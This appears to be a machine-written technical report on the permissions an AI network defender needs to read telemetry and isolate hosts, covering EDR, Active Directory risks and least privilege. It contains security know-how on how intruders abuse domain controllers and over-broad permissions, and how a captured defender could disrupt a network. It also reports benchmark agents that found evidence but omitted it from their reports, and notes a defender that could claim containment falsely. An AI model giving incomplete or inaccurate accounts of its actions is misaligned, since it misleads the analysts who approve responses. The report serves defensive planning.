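# The Privileged Access an Autonomous Network Defender Needs

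## What an AI network defender is and what access means

An AI network defender is an AI system that investigates intrusions on a computer network and responds to them, with or without a person approving each action. It needs records of what happens on the network to investigate, and the power to change things there to respond, for example by cutting off a computer or disabling an account. An intruder who gained that power could use it to stop an organisation from operating. This report describes what an AI must be allowed to see and do to defend a network, and how much control over the network that access gives it.

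*Summary of Autonomous Cyber Defense*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applies the term "autonomous cyber defense" to systems that act without human tasking. It notes that experts disagree about these systems' tasks, their operating boundaries, their degree of autonomy and the role of the people managing them. "AI defender" is a wider term, which also covers an assistant that reads alerts, proposes isolating a laptop and waits for an analyst to agree. Access matters for the assistant too, since it may read every log in the organisation and may hold the credential used to isolate the laptop once the analyst approves.

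### Hosts, accounts and domain controllers

A host is any computer on the network, such as a laptop, a server or a machine on a factory floor. An account is an identity that hosts and services recognise, with a password or other credential to prove it. Most accounts belong to people, but a service account belongs to a program, which logs in by itself. An administrator is a person or program whose account has the right to change a system by installing software, altering settings or creating other accounts. These rights may cover a single laptop or the whole network.

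An organisation with hundreds of hosts keeps a directory, a central database of accounts, hosts, groups and the rules that apply to them, instead of a separate list of users on each host. On Windows networks the directory is usually Active Directory. Servers called domain controllers store it and check passwords and permissions against it. Microsoft also sells a cloud directory, Entra ID, which many organisations run alongside Active Directory.

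Whoever controls a domain controller controls the network. Microsoft's *Securing domain controllers against attack* explains that a domain controller can read and write anything in the directory's database, so an intruder with privileged access to one can corrupt or destroy every system and account that the directory manages. The organisation can trust that directory again only if it restores a known good backup and closes the gap that let the intruder in. A well-prepared intruder can do irreparable damage in minutes or hours. Some accounts have comparable power. Microsoft's *Best Practices for Securing Active Directory* names three built-in groups whose members have the highest privileges by default: Enterprise Admins, Domain Admins and Administrators.

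According to the Australian Signals Directorate's *Detecting and mitigating Active Directory compromises*, intruders who attack Active Directory have the immediate aim of gaining more privileges and taking control of a domain. Microsoft's *How cyberattackers exploit domain controllers using ransomware* (2025) reports that intruders breached a domain controller in more than 78% of the human-operated attacks the company saw, and that in more than 35% a domain controller was the main machine from which the ransomware spread. Microsoft sells a product against such attacks and does not give the number of cases behind the percentages.

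### An intrusion at an example firm

An invented firm has 424 hosts: 400 laptops, 20 servers, 2 domain controllers, a backup server and a workstation that runs a packaging line. An employee falls for a phishing email, a message that tricks its reader into opening a harmful file or giving up a password, and an intruder takes over the employee's laptop. The intruder steals the password of a service account from the laptop and uses that account's access to log in to the file server, one of the 20 servers. From there, the intruder tries to break into a domain controller.

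If the attempt succeeds, the intruder can copy the stored form of every user's password, create new administrators and send ransomware to most of the other hosts at once. If somebody stops it at the file server, the firm has lost a laptop, a password and perhaps some documents.

### From alert to recovery

The people who defend a network against attacks work in a security operations centre, or SOC. MITRE's *11 Strategies of a World-Class Cybersecurity Operations Center* (2022), a handbook from a not-for-profit company that does research for the US government, calls the SOC the focal point for detecting, analysing and responding to incidents. Large organisations staff their own SOCs. Small businesses often give the work to an employee who already has another job, or to an outside provider.

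*Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes the work from the first sign of an incident to repair. It starts with events, which are anything observable on a computer system, such as a login or a software update. There are far too many events for people to read, so software filters them and raises alerts. An analyst then triages the alerts, checking whether each one reflects a real incident and how urgent it is. In the example, an alert might report that the service account has logged in to the file server from a laptop it never uses.

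The analyst then works out what happened, in what order, and which hosts and accounts were involved. Nelson and colleagues advise checking other potential targets as well as the machines known to be affected, because an undetected intrusion can continue indefinitely. In containment, the SOC stops the intrusion from spreading by blocking the stolen account and isolating the laptop, which means cutting it off from everything except the channel defenders use to manage it. In eradication, staff remove what the intruder left behind, such as malware, and fix the flaw that gave entry. In recovery, they restore systems from clean backups, rebuild machines and change passwords, which often takes weeks or months.

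SANS, a security training company, points out that a SOC protects an organisation's assets without owning them and struggles to be effective without a clear charter and the authority to act. MITRE recommends a charter signed by executives. Nelson and colleagues want the incident policy to name the roles that may disconnect or shut down equipment, and they note that the leadership may keep the decision on drastic steps such as shutting down a critical service. Human defenders therefore already work with divided authority, and outsiders can hold a great deal of it. Service providers often have privileged access to their customers' systems, and Nelson and colleagues tell organisations to plan for a malicious insider or a break-in at the provider. An AI defender that a vendor runs from its own cloud raises the same concern.

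Much of this happens through endpoint detection and response (EDR), software on each host that records activity, such as the programs that start and the connections they open, and carries out responses that defenders order from a central console. It lets an analyst examine and isolate any of the 400 laptops from one screen, without having to find the machine. Research prototypes of autonomous defenders have often ignored EDR. Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues (2026), in *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations*, observe that the usual training simulators force an agent to relearn what EDR already does, whereas a human analyst would combine the existing tools. The simulators also assume complete information about the network, but real defenders work with partial, noisy and often late information. An AI defender built on an EDR console avoids the relearning, but it has whatever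 access the console has.

Microsoft's account of an attack on a small-to-medium manufacturer shows that a defender may need power over administrator accounts and domain controllers. The intruder, who probably entered through the company's remote-access service, tried to harvest stored passwords from many hosts at once, and Microsoft's EDR product contained the first stolen user account. The intruder then obtained a domain administrator's credentials, possibly from machines that did not run the product, logged in to a domain controller and created two new administrator accounts. When the intruder started the ransomware on the domain controller, the product contained the stolen administrator account, one of the new accounts and the intruder's own device. The intruder then used the other new account to begin encrypting hosts across the network. The product contained that account and the domain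 controller, which blocked the encryption on the hosts it protected. This is a single success showcased by the vendor, but a defender with power over only laptops and ordinary users could have done nothing more after containing the first account.

### Four kinds of access

"Access" in these accounts covers several different powers, and the risks of one say little about the risks of another. Four are worth keeping apart:

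- Reading telemetry: seeing the records of activity that hosts, networks and identity systems send to the defenders.
- Acting on one host: isolating a laptop, stopping a program on it, deleting a file or running a command.
- Acting on identities or the whole network: disabling an account, resetting passwords, or changing a rule that applies to every host.
- Changing permissions: deciding what accounts and programs may do, including the defender's own.

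A vendor can divide some of these permissions finely. Microsoft's reference list of permissions for Graph, the interface through which programs read and change an organisation's Microsoft cloud services, includes one permission to read the audit logs of all services and separate ones for the logs of the email system, the file store and the cloud directory. An organisation could therefore let an AI defender read login records but not records about email.

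Changing permissions differs from the other three because a defender can use it to gain any of them. The same list includes a warning that a permission called AppRoleAssignment.ReadWrite.All allows an application to grant additional privileges to itself, to other applications or to any user. An AI defender that held only this permission could not initially isolate a single laptop, but within five minutes it could hold most of the organisation's cloud permissions. In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder pointed out in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* that to learn whether someone can reach a file, one must check whether they have access now, whether they can change the file's access rules, whether they can change who may change those rules, and so on.

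### Permission and effective authority

What access makes possible can differ from what an administrator intends to allow. Karp (2026), in a mailing-list discussion among computer security specialists, gives the example of a person who has permission to call a service. If the service updates a database in response, that person has the authority to make the update, even though no rule mentions the database. An AI defender's effective authority is everything it can bring about with its access, directly or indirectly.

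At the example firm, the gap between a permission's description and the power it gives depends on the host. Suppose the defender may run commands on any single machine, which on paper counts as "acting on one host". That description is accurate for a laptop, but on a domain controller the same permission gives control of the directory, and with it nearly every account in the firm. The backup server is nearly as sensitive, because a copy of a domain controller contains the same password data as the original. The effect of isolation also depends on the host. Cutting off one laptop inconveniences one employee, while cutting off both domain controllers can stop everybody from logging in.

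Management software is a common way for a small permission to become broad authority. Microsoft advises organisations to patch domain controllers separately from other machines, because anyone who takes over the software that manages all computers can use it to destroy all of them. Microsoft applies the same reasoning to the most sensitive tier of a network, which now includes every asset that can directly or indirectly control the directory, according to Practical 365's *Protect Your Crown Jewels Against Active Directory Compromise*. An EDR console that can run commands on a domain controller therefore belongs in that tier, as does an AI defender with full use of the console.

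A permission's name is a poor guide to the power it gives. Application.ReadWrite.All sounds like a right to edit a catalogue of programs, but it also covers managing the programs' credentials. Microsoft warns that its holder can therefore act as those programs and use their privileges. A permission can also seem more powerful than it is. *Directory.ReadWrite.All Is Not As Powerful As You Might Think* (2024), from SpecterOps, a security company that studies attacks on directories, found that misleading or incorrect documentation had exaggerated that permission's power, which could draw administrators' attention away from more dangerous ones. SpecterOps adds that Microsoft Graph changes all the time, so any permission could become more powerful without anyone granting anything new.

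Some of the excess comes from the permissions vendors offer. If the only permission that covers a task also covers ten others, even a careful administrator has to allow all eleven or none. The options are improving. According to Office 365 for IT Pros' *New Graph Permissions Pose Questions for Microsoft 365 Tenants* (2026), Microsoft has added a permission that only lets a program create new application registrations, to reduce overuse of Application.ReadWrite.All, and two narrower permissions for user accounts.

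### Least privilege, and why defence strains it

Saltzer and Schroeder supplied the principles by which engineers still judge such arrangements. Under least privilege, every program and user should operate with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. This mainly limits the damage from an accident or error, but it also reduces the number of programs to examine when somebody misuses a privilege. Separation of privilege is the principle that a lock with two keys is safer than a lock with one if different people, programs or organisations hold the keys, because no single accident, deception or breach of trust can then open it. Their examples were the bank's safe-deposit box and the nuclear weapon that fires only when two people give the correct command. They also warned that any mechanism on which all users depend needs special care, because a fault in it affects everyone. EDR, with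 one console over 424 hosts, is such a mechanism.

Least privilege works best when the job is known in advance. A payroll clerk who needs the payroll system this month will need it next month too. A defender's job depends on what an intruder does, and organisations, as Nelson and colleagues write, control neither their adversaries' tactics nor the timing of the next incident. In the example, the first response requires permission to act on only two hosts, the laptop and the file server, and one account. But the phishing email could have caught any of the 400 laptops, and the firm learns which one only after the intruder is inside. The firm must therefore either grant the permission for all 400 beforehand or leave the defender unable to act during the first part of the incident.

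A defender is much less certain about where it will need to act than about what it will need to do. Whichever laptop an intruder takes, the first useful step is likely to be isolating it, and the power to isolate any laptop is far smaller than the power to administer every laptop. A defender may therefore need permission to act on a very wide range of machines, but only in a few ways. This argument weakens later in an intrusion, because removing an intruder's hidden accounts or rebuilding a server requires deeper access than containment does, though there is usually more time to ask for it.

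Separation of privilege, which requires a second party to approve an action, is also harder to maintain when time is short. Microsoft describes ransomware campaigns that encrypt hundreds or thousands of devices within minutes, and attacks run by AI leave even less time, so an approver who is asleep can't help. Adding an approval step also doesn't always create an independent check. If the AI defender proposes isolating a device in the EDR console and an analyst approves it in the same console, an intruder who captures the console's administrator account may be able to both propose and approve isolations.

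## What the defender needs to see

An AI defender can't contain an intrusion until it knows which hosts and accounts the intruder has reached, and the evidence is usually scattered across several kinds of telemetry. In *An Empirical Study of Observability Limits in Advanced Software Supply Chain Attacks*, Tan, Brierley and colleagues (2026) staged seven attacks modelled on real incidents and recorded them with many kinds of log at once. The best single source recovered fewer than 40% of the expected attack steps, and a pair of complementary sources recovered about 1.6 times as many as one source did. A further source helped only if it recorded a missing step and shared an identifier, such as a process number or network address, with the other evidence. These recovery rates understate what the logs held, because the team matched events with deliberately cautious rules. When the team checked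 14 missing steps by hand, the rules had overlooked the evidence for ten, and the evidence for the other four was ambiguous.

### Six sources of telemetry

A **host sensor** is the part of an EDR product that runs on the host. Besides programs and connections, it records which files each program writes. According to *Mutate to Bypass* (2026), EDR sensors place hooks in the software libraries that programs use, and also receive notifications from the kernel, the core of the operating system, in case malware gets around the hooks. Code in the kernel has almost unlimited power over the host, and a fault there can crash it, as a CrowdStrike update did to millions of Windows computers in 2024. Without host sensors, a defender can't see most of what happens inside a machine. *APTInvestBench* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs an intrusion in which host records proved that the web server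 program had created a suspicious file, which the network records could not prove.

**Sign-in logs** record which account logged in, from where and to which system. They matter most once an intruder has a valid password, because the intruder can then log in without malware. At the example firm, they include the service account's unusual login to the file server. A cloud provider writes the sign-in logs for its own directory, so the defender needs only permission to read them. On a Windows network, the domain controllers write the logs, and it is safer to have the controllers send copies to another server than to give a collector administrator rights on them.

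Records from domain controllers can also expose DCSync, a technique in which an intruder imitates a domain controller and asks a real one for the stored form of users' passwords. De La Torre explains in *Bitdefender GravityZone*, a security vendor's account of a product test, that DCSync leaves few traces because it uses a legitimate protocol. A defender can spot it because the request comes from a machine that is not a domain controller.

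**Network flows.** A flow record lists a connection's endpoints, time and data volume, but not its content. Firewalls, switches and cloud networks produce these records, so the collector needs rights on the network equipment but none on the hosts. Flows cover machines that have no sensor, such as printers, network appliances and perhaps the workstation that runs the firm's packaging line. Without flow records, the defender may not detect an intruder working from such a machine until the intruder connects to a host that has a sensor.

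**Decrypted traffic.** To read encrypted connections, an organisation needs a gateway that decrypts, inspects and re-encrypts them. Every host must trust this gateway to stand in for any website, so whoever controls it can read or alter almost anything employees send. The benefit may be small. In the attacks that Tan and colleagues staged, 37 of 47 steps left recognisable traces. Encryption hid only one of the other ten, and the remaining nine were commands that ran only in a program's memory. All six data thefts left traces, although at least two of the seven attacks used unencrypted connections. Decryption would also show which documents the intruder took.

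**Cloud audit logs** record administrative actions in a cloud service, such as creating an account or granting a permission. The provider generates them, so the customer installs nothing. Without them, a defender can miss an attack that hardly touches the organisation's own hosts. In one of the seven staged attacks, the intruder found leftover credentials on an exposed service and used them to enter and alter a store of software components. Tan and colleagues report that adding logs of permissions and programmatic requests brings outsized gains in such cases.

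**Asset inventories.** An inventory lists the organisation's hosts, their owners, their software and whether they have a sensor. Without one, a defender can't tell whether a host with no alerts is safe or has no sensor. A scanner that compiles the inventory by logging in to every host needs an account that works on all 424 machines at the example firm, which would make that account valuable to an attacker. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence* suggests using AI to find unmonitored machines from network telemetry, which avoids those logins.

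### From the sensor to the query

Suppose the employee at the example firm opens the phishing attachment and a hidden program starts. The Windows kernel notifies the sensor on the laptop. The sensor records the time, the user, the program's name, the full command that started it and the program that launched it, then sends the record to the EDR product's central server, which stores it with records from the other hosts. A few minutes later, the AI defender searches those records for programs that the laptop's email software launched in the past hour and finds this one.

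The sensor needed power over the laptop, but the AI defender needed only an account on the central store with permission to search it. The defender can't use that account to stop the hidden program, and an intruder who stole its credential couldn't use it to log in to the laptop. The central copy of the logs also survives if the intruder deletes those on the laptop. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), an alert from the US government's cybersecurity agency, tells organisations to gather their logs in a separate platform and protect them from tampering.

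AI agents can investigate well with this kind of access. Wang and colleagues built 56 attacks from published incident reports and placed them among 16.4 million generated log records, fewer than 0.07% of which belonged to an attack. In the main tests, which used ten of the attacks, an agent received three alerts, one of them real, and could only search and read records. Looking up the alerts alone returned enough evidence to prove 16.4% of the attack actions provable from the full logs. After investigating further, MiniMax-M3 had retrieved enough to prove 59.0%, and GPT-6 Astra enough to prove 80.3%.

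The agents often failed to report evidence they had found. On average across eleven models and seven sets of logs, they retrieved sufficient evidence for 44.3% of the provable actions but cited it for only 25.0%. This matters if a person has to approve containment, because that person may see only the report.

### What EDR products miss

An AI defender can't find an event that the sensor never recorded, however capable it is. AV-Comparatives' *EDR Detection Validation Certification Test 2026* (2026), from an independent testing laboratory, measured what security products recorded during a 14-step attack that began with a phishing email and ended at a domain controller. The testers switched off blocking so that the attack could run to the end. They then checked whether each step had raised an alert or left a searchable record, using only the central console. An AI defender with read access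 would have roughly the same view.

In AV-Comparatives' 14-step test, Sangfor's product alerted on 4 steps and recorded 13, G Data's alerted on 5 and recorded 11, and Bitdefender's alerted on 11 and recorded all 14. Neither Sangfor's product nor G Data's recorded the last step, DCSync. These results come from the better products, since AV-Comparatives publishes a report only if a product made at least two-thirds of the steps visible. It lists nine products that passed.

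An AI defender needs to read a security product's records as well as its alerts, because the product can record steps of an attack without alerting on them. An AI that received only the alerts from Sangfor's product would miss nine recorded steps. AVLab's *Detailed EDR_XDR Solutions Overview* (2026) reports that CrowdStrike's Falcon recorded all seven steps of a simulated attack but alerted on only three. Falcon raised no alert when the attacker ran commands on a second machine. In a later scenario, a script directed by an outside AI model succeeded in collecting information about the system, compressing it and sending it out. Falcon produced neither an alert nor any relevant telemetry, so permission to read its records would not have helped.

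Records can also give a false picture of when and how often something happened. Prinos and Brush (2026), in *Closing the Sim-to-Real Gap*, ran 20 automated attacks on an eight-host laboratory network that used Microsoft Defender. For one family of blocking rules, Microsoft reports an event at most once an hour for each process, so ten blocks may appear as one. Neither of the two rules they studied logged a block within a minute of a matching attack action, and the typical gap was between 8 and 24 minutes. They also found 15 actions that appeared to the attacker to have been blocked, two of which had no matching record in the telemetry. Fifteen cases are too few for a reliable rate, but they show that a missing record doesn't prove that nothing happened.

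Some gaps come from the detection rules. Virkud, Inam and colleagues, in *How does Endpoint Detection use the MITRE ATT&CK Framework?*, compared three commercial rule sets from October 2022 with ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of attackers' techniques. Each set covered 48% to 55% of the 191 techniques, but only 25% or 26% without its low- and medium-risk rules. Fifty-three techniques had no rule in any of the sets. Rules for some of these would cause too many false alarms, some of the techniques take place away from the organisation's hosts, and some are recognisable only to a defender who knows what is normal in that organisation. An AI defender with an inventory and a history of sign-ins might catch some of the last group, which is an argument for giving it broad read access.

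Coverage of a technique is a rough measure, though. *Decoding the MITRE Engenuity ATT&CK Enterprise Evaluation* (2024) found that the visibility of the same technique varied widely between rounds of MITRE's product tests, because attackers can carry out a technique in very different ways.

### Stored records and live collection

An investigator may want to fetch data from the host when the central store lacks it. Prinos and Brush took most of their data from Microsoft's central query interface, but they also pulled Windows event logs directly from each machine because some events did not reliably reach the store. To do this they used Windows Remote Management, which administrators use to configure machines and run commands on them remotely. According to De La Torre, the attacker in the AV-Comparatives test used the same channel to take over the domain controller.

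Live collection therefore needs much more trust than a search of stored logs, even when both return the same event, because an account that can open a general management session on a host to copy a log can usually do other things there too. But live collection is valuable where stored telemetry is weak. For example, a copy of a machine's memory might have revealed some of the nine commands that left no trace in the staged attacks. CISA urges defenders to practise capturing memory and disk images quickly.

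An organisation can split this work between the AI defender and a separate collection service. The AI requests a particular log or memory image, and the service fetches it and puts it in the store, so the AI never holds the login. The service can collect only what is on a permitted list. Because it still needs high privilege on the host, that list has to be short and outside the AI's control.

### Why read access is still power

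An AI with read-only access can't isolate a laptop, but somebody may be able to use the data it reads to do far more harm. If an administrator types a password as part of a command, a sensor that records full commands stores the password too. Decrypted web traffic contains session tokens, which a website accepts as proof that a user has logged in. Anyone who copies a valid token may be able to act as that user without a password. Sign-in logs show when employees start work, where they travel and which systems they use.

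Giving a defender more visibility can also mean collecting more sensitive data. *ADR* (2026) explains that when an employee's AI coding assistant writes a file, EDR records the write but not the prompt that led to it. The paper describes a sensor that gathers prompts, reasoning and tool use from the assistants' local files. With these records, a defender can notice that an assistant asked to summarise a support ticket has instead read secret login keys and contacted an outside server. The records also contain whatever employees typed, which may include customer data, unreleased plans or complaints about a manager.

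Telemetry also reveals the network's weaknesses. The Australian Signals Directorate proposes that AI review samples of logs to find actions an adversary could take without setting off an alert. It also describes a red team, a group that imitates attackers to test an organisation, giving an AI broad access to data on systems, accounts and known flaws. The AI links several minor weaknesses into a route through the network. An intruder who took over an AI defender's reading account could do the same analysis. At the example firm, a few searches would show which machines have no sensor, which service accounts can reach the file server and which laptop a domain administrator last used.

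The data may also leave the organisation if a vendor hosts the AI model, since the model has to receive the records it analyses. The Australian Signals Directorate advises organisations to enforce least privilege and restrict how much data they expose to AI systems.

### Narrowing what the AI can read

Wang and colleagues measured how much evidence a defender loses with fewer logs. They kept the ten attacks the same and calculated what share of the attack actions a defender could prove from the remaining logs.

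| Records available | Attack actions still provable |
|---|---|
| All records | 97.3% |
| All host records and a random half of network event groups | 94.7% |
| Host records only | 85.3% |
| The latest 4 to 8 hours, depending on the source | 65.3% |
| Network records only | 37.3% |

An administrator can limit the AI by table, for instance by granting host records and withholding network records. In this test, that lowered performance by 12 percentage points. The drop was no larger partly because host sensors also record their own machine's connections, so it would be greater on a network where many machines have no sensor. Limiting how far back the AI could search lowered performance by 32 points. The test used very short windows, but real intrusions can last far longer than the simulated ones, so even a 30-day limit could hide how an intruder first got in.

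Limiting the AI to a group of hosts has a more predictable downside. If the example firm's defender could read records from only the 400 laptops, it might see the intruder's connection to the file server but not what they did there. Leaving out the executives' laptops would protect some sensitive records, but it would also leave an intruder a few machines that the AI never checks.

Redaction can hide identities while preserving the links between events. Tan and colleagues replaced identifying details in their logs with salted pseudonyms, which are codes calculated with a secret value so that the same name always gets the same code. An AI defender could follow one coded account from the laptop to the file server without learning whose it was. It would lose any clue in the name, such as the word "backup" in a service account, unless the inventory gave the account's purpose. A person or program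 with the key would have to translate the code before anyone could disable the account. Redacting the commands that started programs would protect more secrets but remove more evidence. In one of the staged attacks, commands recorded on the host revealed a malicious download. A filter that removes only text resembling a password would keep most of that evidence, though it would miss some passwords.

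Logging the AI's queries doesn't reduce the evidence it can see. But a log helps only after the AI has read something, and only if the AI can't edit the log and somebody checks it. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, the search tool kept a list of every record it returned and stopped at 100,000 records or 250 megabytes. A similar cap at the firm could stop a captured AI from copying the whole store, although a large investigation might also reach the cap.

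Withholding records from an AI defender can barely change its overall results, or even improve them, while changing which actions its reports support. Wang and colleagues compared actions that were provable both with all records and with host records alone. The share that the agents' reports supported fell from 27.5% with all records to 25.9% with host records alone, though GPT-5.6-Luna's share rose from 24.4% to 43.9%. Yet 35.5% of the actions that reports had supported with all records lost that support with host records alone, even though the evidence was still there. In one case the agent looked for a file's origin in a web log it no longer had, and never retrieved the host records that proved it. An organisation that narrows its defender's view should therefore rerun the same attacks and compare the results step by step, because the total can stay the same even if the defender misses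 the one step that would have led it to the domain controller.

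## Isolating hosts and blocking traffic

An AI defender can cut a laptop off from the network by asking the EDR service to isolate it. The sensor already on the laptop then blocks the traffic, so the defender doesn't need to log in to the laptop or touch the network equipment. The permission to make this request is narrow, but it can cover every host in the organisation, and it usually includes the power to reconnect a host.

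### From the request to the release

Microsoft's EDR product, Defender for Endpoint, offers isolation as a button in its console and as a request that a program can send. Microsoft's *Take response actions on a device* and its reference pages for programmers describe the process. At the example firm, it would go as follows:

1. **Request.** The AI defender sends the service the laptop's identifier, the type of isolation and a comment giving the reason.
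2. **Permission check.** The request carries a token, a short-lived credential that identifies the program or person asking. A program's token must include a permission named Machine.Isolate. A person needs a role with the permission "Active remediation actions" and access to the device group that contains the laptop.
3. **Order to the sensor.** The service records the action and passes the order to the sensor. If the laptop is offline, the service keeps trying for up to three days, after which somebody has to issue the order again.
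4. **Filtering.** The sensor blocks all traffic except that of certain programs to certain destinations. On Linux it depends on iptables, the system's packet filter.
5. **Management channel.** The laptop stays connected to the Defender service, so it can still send telemetry and receive orders.
6. **Confirmation.** The service's first reply shows only that it has recorded the action. To learn whether the isolation succeeded, the AI defender looks up that record, using a request listed in Microsoft's *MachineAction resource type*.
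7. **Release.** A second request, which needs the same permission, reconnects the laptop.

An isolation order can take effect in seconds. Microsoft reports that during an attack on the direct-selling company QNET, its automatic system decided on isolation 102 seconds after the first alert, started the response 14 seconds later and completed it in another 12. This is one case that Microsoft chose to publicise. Automatic isolation by the host's own sensor is also new, and trackr.live's *Defender's Auto-Isolate Preview* dates the feature's preview release to May 2026. The feature covers only workstations, and the isolation ends after a time limit.

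CrowdStrike's Falcon works in much the same way. According to CrowdStrike's *Hosts*, a contained host can reach only CrowdStrike's cloud and any addresses that the customer has listed in a containment policy. CrowdStrike also supplies a module for containing hosts from a script. If some hosts stay connected, the module puts them in a separate list but doesn't report an overall failure. An AI defender that ignored the list could tell an analyst that it had contained a host while the intruder was still using it.

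### Isolation without an administrator password

To let an AI defender isolate hosts through Microsoft's service, an administrator registers it as an application in Entra ID, selects the Machine.Isolate permission and creates a secret. The defender exchanges the secret for a token, which Microsoft says expires in an hour. The defender doesn't need an administrator password for the laptop or the domain. With this permission alone, it can't read the employee's files, log in to the laptop or run commands on it.

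The firm installed the sensor with administrator rights, which let it change the laptop's network filters. The EDR service can order the sensor to do much more than isolate a host. Microsoft also lets analysts open a remote shell on a host and run scripts, so whoever controls the service has something close to administrator rights on every host with a sensor. Giving the AI defender a narrow permission limits the harm if it makes a mistake or somebody steals its secret, but doesn't protect against an intruder who takes over the service or its main administrator account. An intruder with Application.ReadWrite.All could also isolate hosts under the AI defender's name.

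A customer can grant a narrow permission only if the vendor has built one. Elastic's EDR product, for example, once required the built-in superuser role to isolate a host, according to an older version of its manual, *Host isolation*. It now requires a single privilege, Host Isolation, according to Elastic's *Isolate a host*.

CrowdStrike's permission is broader. The operation that contains a host can also release it, suppress its detections or hide it. Once a host is hidden, CrowdStrike reports no new detections for it. TheHive Project, which makes incident-handling software, lists these actions under one permission to read and write hosts. An AI defender that needed only to contain laptops could therefore also silence the alerts from a domain controller.

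Limiting an AI's tools doesn't necessarily limit what its credential permits. CrowdStrike's *Automate Response* says that an analyst can contain a host through an AI assistant. The company's host tools for such assistants don't include containment, but one of them changes a host's tags, and CrowdStrike warns that this may change which security policies apply to the host. The tagging tool needs the same write permission as containment, so somebody who stole its credential could skip the tool and send a containment request directly.

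### Which hosts the permission covers

The Machine.Isolate permission is not limited to laptops. Microsoft lists the device-group check only for tokens obtained with a user's credentials, so a program with its own token can probably isolate any host listed in the service. The limit of 100 requests a minute offers little protection at the example firm, where a captured AI defender could request the isolation of all 424 hosts in under five minutes.

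The firm could instead have the AI defender act on behalf of a user account whose device groups contain only the 400 laptops. Microsoft then requires both the application and the user to have permission. The firm would have another credential to protect, and the defender could no longer isolate the file server.

An exclusion list instead names the hosts that the defender must leave alone. Microsoft's *Exclude assets from automated responses in automatic attack disruption* explains how a security administrator can exempt device groups and network addresses from the company's automatic containment. Microsoft recommends against exclusions because they make the system less effective against serious attacks. Exempting a device group also affects automated investigation of its hosts. Trend Micro, by contrast, recommends excluding critical devices from certain response actions, because these could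 obstruct key operations.

The disagreement is hard to settle in general because a domain controller is among the most harmful machines both to isolate by mistake and to leave in an intruder's hands. Much depends on whether somebody else can act on the excluded hosts. An exclusion delays containment only a little if an on-call analyst can respond within minutes, but if nobody is awake, an intruder who reaches an excluded host can work there undisturbed until morning. Intruders also have reason to steal the exclusion list, since it shows where the defender won't act.

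Microsoft's exclusion list applies to Microsoft's own automatic responses. A firm that runs a separate AI defender can't assume the list will stop a Machine.Isolate request, so it needs another check. As with live log collection, a small separate service could hold the credential and the list, and refuse any request to isolate a domain controller.

### Other ways to cut traffic

Some hosts have no sensor, and some intrusions call for blocking only one of a host's connections. The methods differ in what they can block and in how much else their credentials allow. The times for firewalls, switches and name servers are typical and vary with the equipment.

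| Method | Credential needed | Reach | Time to take effect | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Host isolation | Machine.Isolate or its equivalent | Nearly all traffic of one host with a sensor | Seconds if the host is online | Send a release request |
| Network firewall rule | Right to change the firewall's rules | Only traffic that crosses the firewall | Seconds to minutes | Delete the rule |
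| Switch port or network segment | Administrator rights on the switch or on the server that controls it | Everything attached to the port | Seconds | Reopen the port or move the host back |
| Blocking by neighbouring hosts | Machine.Isolate | Traffic between the contained machine and hosts with sensors | Up to 5 minutes | Release the machine from containment |
| Domain-name blocking | Right to change the name server or name filter | Name lookups sent through that server | At once for new lookups, later where a host has stored the answer | Remove the name from the blocklist |

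**Firewall rules.** A network firewall can stop an intruder's program from reaching the internet, or stop a laptop from reaching the servers if they are on another segment of the network. Traffic between two laptops on the same segment usually doesn't pass through the firewall. Giving an AI defender full rights over the rules is dangerous because it could open paths as well as close them. Many firewalls can regularly fetch from another server a list of addresses to block. An AI defender with write access only to that list could block an address without being able to change any other rule.

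EDR products can also manage the firewall built into each host. CrowdStrike's *Module Overview* lists a separate permission for this, Firewall Management: WRITE. A firewall rule can apply to many hosts at once, so a mistake in one can cause a much larger outage than isolating the wrong laptop.

**Switch ports.** Closing a switch port isolates any wired machine, including the packaging-line workstation, even if it has no EDR sensor. If the machine does have a sensor, closing the port also cuts its management channel. Moving the machine to a quarantine segment avoids this if the segment still allows traffic to the EDR service. An AI defender needs an accurate map of the wiring before closing a port, because the port may lead to a wireless access point or another switch that serves dozens of people.

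**Neighbouring hosts.** Microsoft can contain a machine that has no sensor by using the sensors on other Windows hosts to block all traffic to and from it. The block stays in place if the machine's address changes. The contained machine can still reach the internet and any device without a sensor, such as a printer. Microsoft recommends containing no more than 100 machines at a time, because containing more can slow the hosts that block the traffic. Containment can also take up to five minutes to take effect, which is a long delay when ransomware can encrypt a network within minutes.

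A program requests this containment with the Machine.Isolate permission, which therefore also covers machines that never had a sensor. One of them might be a router that part of the network depends on. The console warns analysts before they contain a network device and lets them decide whether to continue. Microsoft describes no such warning for requests from programs, so the AI defender should check the asset inventory before requesting containment.

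Blocking a domain name stops malware that looks up its command server by that name, but not malware that connects directly to an IP address or sends its lookups to a DNS server that doesn't apply the block. On Windows networks, domain controllers often answer DNS lookups too. A separate DNS filter lets the AI defender block names without rights on a domain controller.

### When isolation fails or reaches too far

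Isolating a host can cut off its management channel. Microsoft warns that a laptop that sends all its traffic through a virtual private network (VPN) can't reach the Defender service once isolated, and recommends sending Defender's traffic outside the VPN. Hosts that reach the internet through a web proxy may also be unable to recover from full isolation.

If a host stops responding after it is isolated, Microsoft provides a script that forcibly removes the isolation. Each script works on one specific host, expires after three days and supports only certain versions of Windows. Obtaining it requires permission to manage security settings, a higher permission than an ordinary release from isolation needs. Somebody then has to get the script to a machine with no network connection. If an AI defender isolated 200 laptops by mistake and lost contact with them, the firm's staff would have to visit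 or telephone 200 employees.

Isolation can also cut off machines that nobody meant to isolate. When a physical machine runs several virtual servers using Microsoft's Hyper-V software, isolating it blocks network traffic to all of them, even though the request named only one host. The same problem arises less directly with any server that others rely on for logins, name lookups or shared files.

Microsoft's automatic system can contain critical machines, such as domain controllers, more narrowly by blocking only particular ports and directions of traffic. This could keep employees' logins working while stopping some of the connections an intruder would use to spread. However, it leaves more connections open to the intruder than full isolation does, and choosing the ports well requires knowing what the machine does for the rest of the network.

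Some products leave a channel open by default when they isolate a host. Kaspersky, for example, exempts from isolation the traffic devices use to look up domain names and obtain network addresses. This makes it easier for an isolated host to return to normal, but intruders have long hidden stolen data and commands in name lookups.

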